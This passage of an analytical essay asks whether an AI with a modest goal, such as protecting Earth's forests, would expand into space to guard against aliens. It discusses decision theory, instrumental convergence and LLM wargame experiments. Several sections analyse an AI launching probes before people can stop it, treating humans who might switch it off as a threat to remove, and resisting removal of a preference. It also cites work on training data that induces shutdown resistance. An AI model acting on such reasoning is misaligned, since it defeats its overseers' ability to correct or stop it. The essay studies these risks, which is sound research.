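Delay would matter more if a rival were nearby. Suppose aliens 1,000 light years away were starting to expand at half the speed of light, and the AI could expand at the same speed. A delay of 1,000 years would move the border from 500 light years away to 250, and after 2,000 years the aliens would reach the Earth unopposed. The chance of this is very small on the grabby aliens model, but an AI could build its probes early and keep them ready to launch at the first sign of a neighbour. This would work better against slow expanders than against fast ones, which arrive soon after the light that reveals them.

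The AI may also fear that someone at home will stop it. Suppose people or another AI have a 1% chance each year of permanently taking away its ability to launch. In the example where p × r is 0.001, by delaying a year the AI would then lose up to a hundred-thousandth of the forests' value, more than a million times what it would lose from the lost territory.

Even the fear of being stopped doesn't justify launching untested guards if the average q is 0.005, because the AI would do better never to launch. The fear matters when launching already looks slightly better than staying at home. For example, if q is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0015, launching now is worth 0.0002 on average, while testing first and launching only if the tests succeed is worth 0.00045. With a 1% chance of being stopped each year, the AI should wait for the results if the tests take less than about 80 years.

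Telescopes at home can't show everything, so the AI would sometimes have to send observers to learn more. One sent to a star 100 light years away couldn't report back for at least 200 years. The AI could send a few unarmed observers long before it decided whether to post guards, although even these might attract attention.

Acting before learning more could also help in a dispute. If guards are already in place with orders that nobody can change, a rival gains nothing by threatening the AI to make it withdraw them. An AI that first learned how strong the rival was might give in, and the rival might know this. Bostrom notes that the usual proof that information never hurts assumes agents are not transparent to one another. But fixed orders are dangerous when the AI knows little, because its guards might start a war with a civilization that would have left the Earth alone.

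### Should very small chances count at all?

A one in a hundred chance of disaster is not especially small, and people insure their homes against less likely losses. It is harder to say what an AI should do if it puts p × r at one in a trillion and c and q even lower.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, then for one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower chance, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

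Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory ranks a tiny chance of something sufficiently better above any certain good. A timid theory sometimes ranks a slightly riskier prize below a safer one, no matter how much larger the riskier prize is. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

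Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. An AI that valued every extra year of forest equally would give up a guaranteed billion years for a one-in-a-billion chance of 10²⁰ years. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. Such an AI might care about aliens mainly because they could interfere with its search for a way to make the forests last forever.

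Putting an upper limit on value avoids this by ruling out the enormous prizes that make the devil's offers tempting, but it doesn't stop an AI from guarding against unlikely attacks. Defensive expansion is tempting because the launch takes so few resources, and p × r can be larger than c + q however modest the loss would be.

An agent with bounded values may even focus on unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the accepted history is true, the world is already so close to the upper limit of value that benefiting everyone alive would add almost nothing. An agent with bounded values may therefore choose an action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real over one that benefits everyone only if the history is true. Similarly, if an AI wants 32 paperclips to keep existing and is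 almost certain they will, it can improve its prospects only in the unlikely cases where something threatens them.

Risk aversion doesn't help either. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which Beckstead and Thomas discuss, a risk-averse agent gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. The forest AI would then worry more about both hostile aliens and its own guards.

Another approach is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. The AI's decision then depends on how finely it divides up the possibilities. A 1% chance of an attack in the next billion years is the same as a one in a million chance in each of 10,000 periods of 100,000 years. If the AI judged each period separately with a threshold of one in 100,000, it would ignore them all and never post a guard.

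To avoid this, Beckstead and Thomas formulate a version called tail discounting, which adds together the chances of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one before comparing the total with the threshold. If the threshold were one in 10,000, the AI would take precautions until its total chance of losing the forests fell to that level, then stop if further precautions used anything it valued. But tail discounting still uses the ignored outcomes to break ties, so if more guards used nothing the AI valued, it would keep adding them as long as they made the forests safer.

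Beckstead and Thomas consider this theory implausible too. Near the threshold, a tiny change in probability outweighs any difference in value. For example, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that the paradox doesn't force anyone to choose among such theories. It claims that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can rationally do without it, as they have for most of history. An AI could do without formal decision theory only if its designers had given it another way to make decisions.

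A more practical reason to distrust arguments from tiny probabilities is that, as Beckstead and Thomas mention, it is natural in real situations of this kind to wonder whether the evidence may be unreliable or a trick. The forest AI could misjudge the dangers of expanding as easily as the benefits. If p × r is one in a trillion and the AI wants a guard in each of 2 billion galaxies, it has to know that each guard has less than a 1 in 2 × 10²¹ chance of destroying the forests.

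## How much do possible aliens add to the danger of modest AI goals?

Possible aliens make a modest goal more dangerous only if the AI would otherwise leave the extra resources alone. Suppose 80% of AIs with modest goals would expand for other reasons, and half of the rest would expand out of fear of aliens. Aliens then raise the share that expand by ten percentage points. If only 10% would expand for other reasons, and half of the rest would still expand out of fear, the increase would be 45 points.

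### Reasons that have nothing to do with aliens

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people would have several separate reasons to kill them. It could burn living things for energy, or enclose the Sun in a Dyson swarm and leave the Earth to freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a serious rival. Soares calls the outcome "overdetermined", and none of these reasons involves aliens.

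The first two apply to AIs that want as much energy as they can get. The forest AI would be destroying what it wants to protect. Even an AI that wants energy would gain little from burning life on Earth. Soares roughly recalls that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. A complete Dyson swarm would take less than a thousandth of a second to collect as much energy as all life on Earth contains.

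The third reason does apply to the forest AI. People might switch it off, change its goal or build a rival, and they might also cut down the forests. If there were a 10% chance that people would cause the loss of the forests, removing that threat would be worth up to a tenth of the forests' value to the AI, compared with a thousandth for guards against aliens in the earlier example.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats this conflict as a game. People either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Peace and mutual attack can both be stable, and the AI has more reason to fight if it expects an attack soon. Aliens could make peace harder to keep. If the AI planned to guard against them by launching probes that nobody could recall, people would have a reason to stop it before the launch.

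The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. At Ord's rate of loss, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies, which is within Christiano's range. He also thought that an advanced AI could protect itself from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

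Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. He thought the most likely cause was war between powerful AIs, because an AI that moved a few days faster than its rival might win a much larger share of everything. A weak AI might also kill people because it had no safer way to control them. Both dangers are greatest early on, long before aliens are likely to matter.

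In a race against distant aliens, the AI would gain little from such haste. A two-day delay would move the eventual border by at most one light-day, so the AI wouldn't need to wreck the Earth's climate to avoid the delay.

### When would aliens make the difference?

The table compares four reasons the forest AI might have for taking more than it needs to look after the forests.

| Reason | When it matters most | What would end it | What the AI would want |
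|---|---|---|---|
| People might interfere | While the AI is new | People can no longer stop it | Control on Earth |
| Someone might build a rival AI | While others can still build one | The AI becomes a secure singleton | Control of computers and factories |
| The AI might have made a mistake | Before a decision it can't reverse | Further checks are worth almost nothing | Sensors and computers, mostly near home |
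| Aliens might arrive | Hundreds of millions of years from now | The goal ends | Guards as far out as the return radius |

Aliens matter most to an AI with an open-ended local goal and no rivals left at home. The first two reasons no longer apply to it, and it can inspect its forests without leaving the Solar System. Its only use for distant galaxies would be to guard against aliens, since an open-ended goal means it will always have something to protect.

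An AI with a local goal, such as preserving Earth's forests, might expand even without aliens. Bostrom's planet example shows that tiny improvements in planning or protection could justify using resources when doing so sacrifices almost nothing. But the agents the AI sent to guard distant space might attack Earth. If expansion had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the forests, an improvement worth a billionth of their value wouldn't justify it, while protection from aliens worth a thousandth would. Possible aliens therefore add most to the danger when they turn a negligible reason for expanding into one large enough to outweigh the risks.

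Possible aliens add much less danger when an AI has other goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would take distant galaxies even if there were no aliens, and one that only has to make 32 paperclips would soon finish and have little left to defend.

### Would defensive expansion harm people?

The AI could expand without taking anything people need. A Dyson swarm could leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight and lose almost none of the Sun's energy. The forest AI would need that gap anyway to keep its forests alive. A small part of a full swarm would be enough to launch its guards.

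People could still lose most of their future in space. A guard that kept aliens out of a galaxy might also turn away human settlers, because their descendants could become rivals. The AI wouldn't need the galaxy, but sharing it would make it harder to guard. If expansion provoked an attack, people on Earth would be in as much danger as the forests.

An AI that hid from aliens might be worse for people than one that expanded. Transmitters, city lights and pollution make the Earth easier to find, so the AI would have a reason to control how everyone lived and to stop people from launching probes.

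Aliens could also give an AI a reason to keep people alive, for example to look trustworthy to civilizations it meets later. Soares accepts that an AI might record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, though this is a poor substitute for leaving people alone.

### Would most AIs want more resources?

The wider claim that AIs with almost any goal would seek resources is open to dispute. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he values the money less than the time it would take to earn it.

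Gallow proves that in any single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. When it has more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one example with three actions, the agent's chances of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%, going from the least uncertain results to the most. He also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later and, in many simple cases, towards keeping its present desires. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or staying alive.

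Having more choices later doesn't always make an agent safer. Gallow describes an agent that can either stop playing and live or play Russian roulette, with the same two options after every round it survives. An agent with random desires is more likely to prefer playing, because playing leads to more possible choices. Similarly, sending guards to other galaxies could give the AI more choices or leave it with a fleet it can't recall.

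His results are a good reason not to assume that most possible AIs would expand to guard against aliens. They don't show that the forest AI wouldn't, because its desires aren't random. Its choice depends on whether guards would help it get what it wants and what drawbacks they would have. Gallow's warning about drawbacks applies here too, since a drawback is something the agent doesn't want. The drawbacks of launching guards are small for the forest AI only because it doesn't mind dismantling asteroids.

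Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that wanting some power is very different from wanting enough to disempower humanity. Most people could use more money, but they wouldn't rob a bank for it, because they also care about other people and the law. An AI that cared about people as well as forests might likewise refuse to protect the forests by force. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it answered that it would not. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer about an imaginary case may not match what it would do with real power.

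Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the wider claim. He shows that several kinds of power are useful to agents with randomly chosen goals, though no single measure can rank every pair of options. An agent that is content with most outcomes especially wants protection against the few worst ones. An AI with a modest goal fits this description, and an alien attack could be one of those worst outcomes.

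Tarsney also argues that near-absolute power would tempt most such agents unless the downsides were very large or their prospects without it were already very good. An AI with a modest goal might expect to do well without seeking power, but fear of aliens would make it less optimistic. Yet powerful aliens would also put absolute power out of reach, and Tarsney thinks it is harder to predict that agents will seek power when they have many strong rivals.

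Critics of Bostrom's case for cosmic expansion object that an AI could have goals that rule out expansion, such as keeping nature unspoiled, using few resources or staying inside the Solar System. A modest goal limits expansion only if it covers the AI's methods as well as the result. An AI that wants to keep the Earth unspoiled has a reason to send guards elsewhere, while one that wants all of space to stay unspoiled, or doesn't want to leave the Solar System, has a reason to stay at home.

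Another objection is that Bostrom pays too little attention to other civilizations, which might stop an AI from claiming most of the reachable universe. If they exist, the AI will probably get less territory, but it will also have more to defend against. The usual reply is that they may not exist, which Sandberg and colleagues' estimates support.

Critics also argue that a superintelligence would have the common sense to reject an absurd plan, and might reconsider its goals as people do. But an AI can understand what its designers meant without caring about it. Similarly, people who learned that their creator had designed them to have as many children as possible wouldn't necessarily give up contraception. An AI that uses its present goal to judge changes to that goal will usually prefer to keep it, which fits Gallow's finding about desires.

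### Should people build AI faster?

Naudé concludes that the alien threat is a reason to speed up AI development, because people may need AI to detect and resist alien civilizations. He also recommends sustaining economic growth until humanity can build such an AI and expand into the Galaxy, and putting more effort into explaining the apparent absence of aliens. He argues that an alien AI may eventually wipe out humanity if we don't have an AI of our own, and that having one would give us at least a small chance of survival.

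This is a better argument for building defences eventually than for hurrying. In the two grabby aliens examples used earlier, the chance that aliens would reach an undefended Earth during any one of the next few decades is between about 1 in 400 million and 1 in 120 million. Building AI ten years sooner would therefore do more harm than good if it increased the chance of an AI catastrophe by even one in a million.

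Naudé wants humanity to become able to expand into the Galaxy, but he suggests that it may be wise to keep radio silence and avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization. He acknowledges that people may be projecting their own habits onto alien AIs, which might prefer to cooperate or keep to themselves. He also calls his paper a thought experiment whose assumptions may be wrong.

Soares has also argued that permanently giving up superintelligence would be a mistake, because aliens or their AIs would probably overpower humanity eventually. He put the chance at about 80%, with 50 points from evolved aliens and 30 from misaligned AIs that aliens had built, but described such numbers as rough and unstable. His estimate is well above the 5% to 50% that seemed defensible for any arrival, friendly or hostile. Unlike Naudé, Soares favours delaying superintelligence until people know how to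 give it the right goals, and even a thousand years of delay would be very different from never building it.

Others think the same danger calls for restraint instead. Dam's results somewhat support cooperating with a civilization that is already well understood, though few civilizations separated by light years could understand each other that well. If cooperation is best when nobody else intervenes, it can remain best even when an unseen civilization is almost certain to intervene, as long as no unseen civilization is expected to help.

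### Could designers remove the motive?

One proposal is to build early AIs that don't think about distant civilizations, mainly to prevent problems inside the AI. An AI trying to predict what an alien superintelligence would do might simulate one in so much detail that the simulated mind could escape, threaten the AI or convince it that aliens control its surroundings. Detailed simulations might also contain minds that can suffer. An early AI with limited tasks has no obvious need to take these risks.

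Christiano was unconvinced and warned that raising such strange-sounding dangers without strong evidence would make real ones harder to take seriously. Yudkowsky replied that the danger is greatest when an AI has enormous computing power but goals that keep it from using much of that power, because a mind simulated inside the AI might have no such limits.

An AI that never considered aliens would have no reason to expand because of them. But it might still prepare for unknown threats from space and decide that distant guards would help. Designers would also have to stop it from thinking about aliens, a possibility that arises naturally in astronomy. If aliens did exist, people would have to prepare for them without the AI's help.

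In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché suggests giving early AIs an active preference against settling space, as part of a "Plan B" for cases in which people fail to give an AI the right goals. A misaligned AI that stayed at home would at least leave distant resources to others. Designers could remove the preference once they had made the AI corrigible, meaning that it would accept changes to its goals.

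The value of this plan depends on whether aliens exist and how they would use the space. If they would settle most of it anyway, and would on average use it about as well as a civilization from Earth, a misaligned AI that stays at home does less damage to the long-term future. If there are no aliens, the space stays empty. The plan therefore works best in the kind of universe where an AI has the strongest defensive reason to expand.

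The preference would have to outweigh that reason. In the earlier example, the AI would need to dislike expansion by more than a thousandth of what the forests are worth to it. The preference would also have to apply to building another AI without the same restriction and to persuading people to launch the probes. And if the AI tended to preserve its desires, it might resist people's attempts to remove the preference.

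Even if hostile aliens exist, a short restriction would guard against a hasty launch while losing very little territory. It would do nothing to stop the AI from taking over the Earth.

Later training could also weaken the preference by accident. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used an automated search to find small sets of ordinary-looking training examples that changed a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. They found thousands of these sets, covering eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and siding with the Trisolarans, the aliens in Liu's novels. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the data correctly named a behaviour it caused, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The effects were often modest, but 72% of the datasets measurably affected all five other models tested.

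### Have researchers tested alien-threat reasoning in AI models?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI with a modest goal would seek more resources because it feared aliens. Ye and colleagues instead tested which side a model would take.

The closest experiment is in *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024), where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played civilizations that could cooperate, build up their forces or launch wars of annihilation. Each civilization started out pacifist, militarist or isolationist. News took longer to travel between distant civilizations, as it would in space.

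Xue and colleagues programmed militarist civilizations to always attack weaker ones, so the attacks are not evidence of what the models would have chosen. They nevertheless present the attacks as support for Stephen Hawking's warning against revealing the Earth's location. Many of the civilizations also had names from science fiction, such as Klingon and Borg, which may have encouraged the models to repeat familiar stories.

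The effects of delay are more informative. When news arrived late, GPT-4 changed its actions towards other civilizations 62% of the time as a militarist and 21% as a pacifist. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 37% and 9%. With delays, militarists that met an equal or stronger civilization prepared for war before attacking. Isolationists sometimes watched their neighbours for a while, then offered to cooperate with those that seemed harmless. These results don't show whether a model would claim empty space as a precaution.

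Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested fear of attack in a setting without aliens. Four language models played a game in which each player could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who could exchange messages | 42.5% |
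| Two players who knew there would be ten rounds | 100% |

When attacks happened in the basic game, they almost always came in the first round. But Chupilkin told the models that attacking a passive opponent was the best outcome, better than lasting peace. An AI that only wanted to protect a planet would prefer this only if it considered its neighbour a threat. The result suggests that more players could make restraint harder and messages could make it easier, although civilizations might wait millions of years for a reply.

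*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examines how well advanced models predict and understand their opponents in simulated nuclear crises. Those opponents are already present, but an AI considering defensive expansion would have to prepare for aliens that may not exist.

Researchers could test this directly by giving a model a local goal, secure control of its planet and a choice of defences. They could then change only what they told it about aliens, and compare how often it chose to expand. They could repeat the test with goals that end after a thousand years, and with guards that might turn on the model. If the model expanded just as often when told that space was certainly empty, the possibility of aliens would not be the reason.
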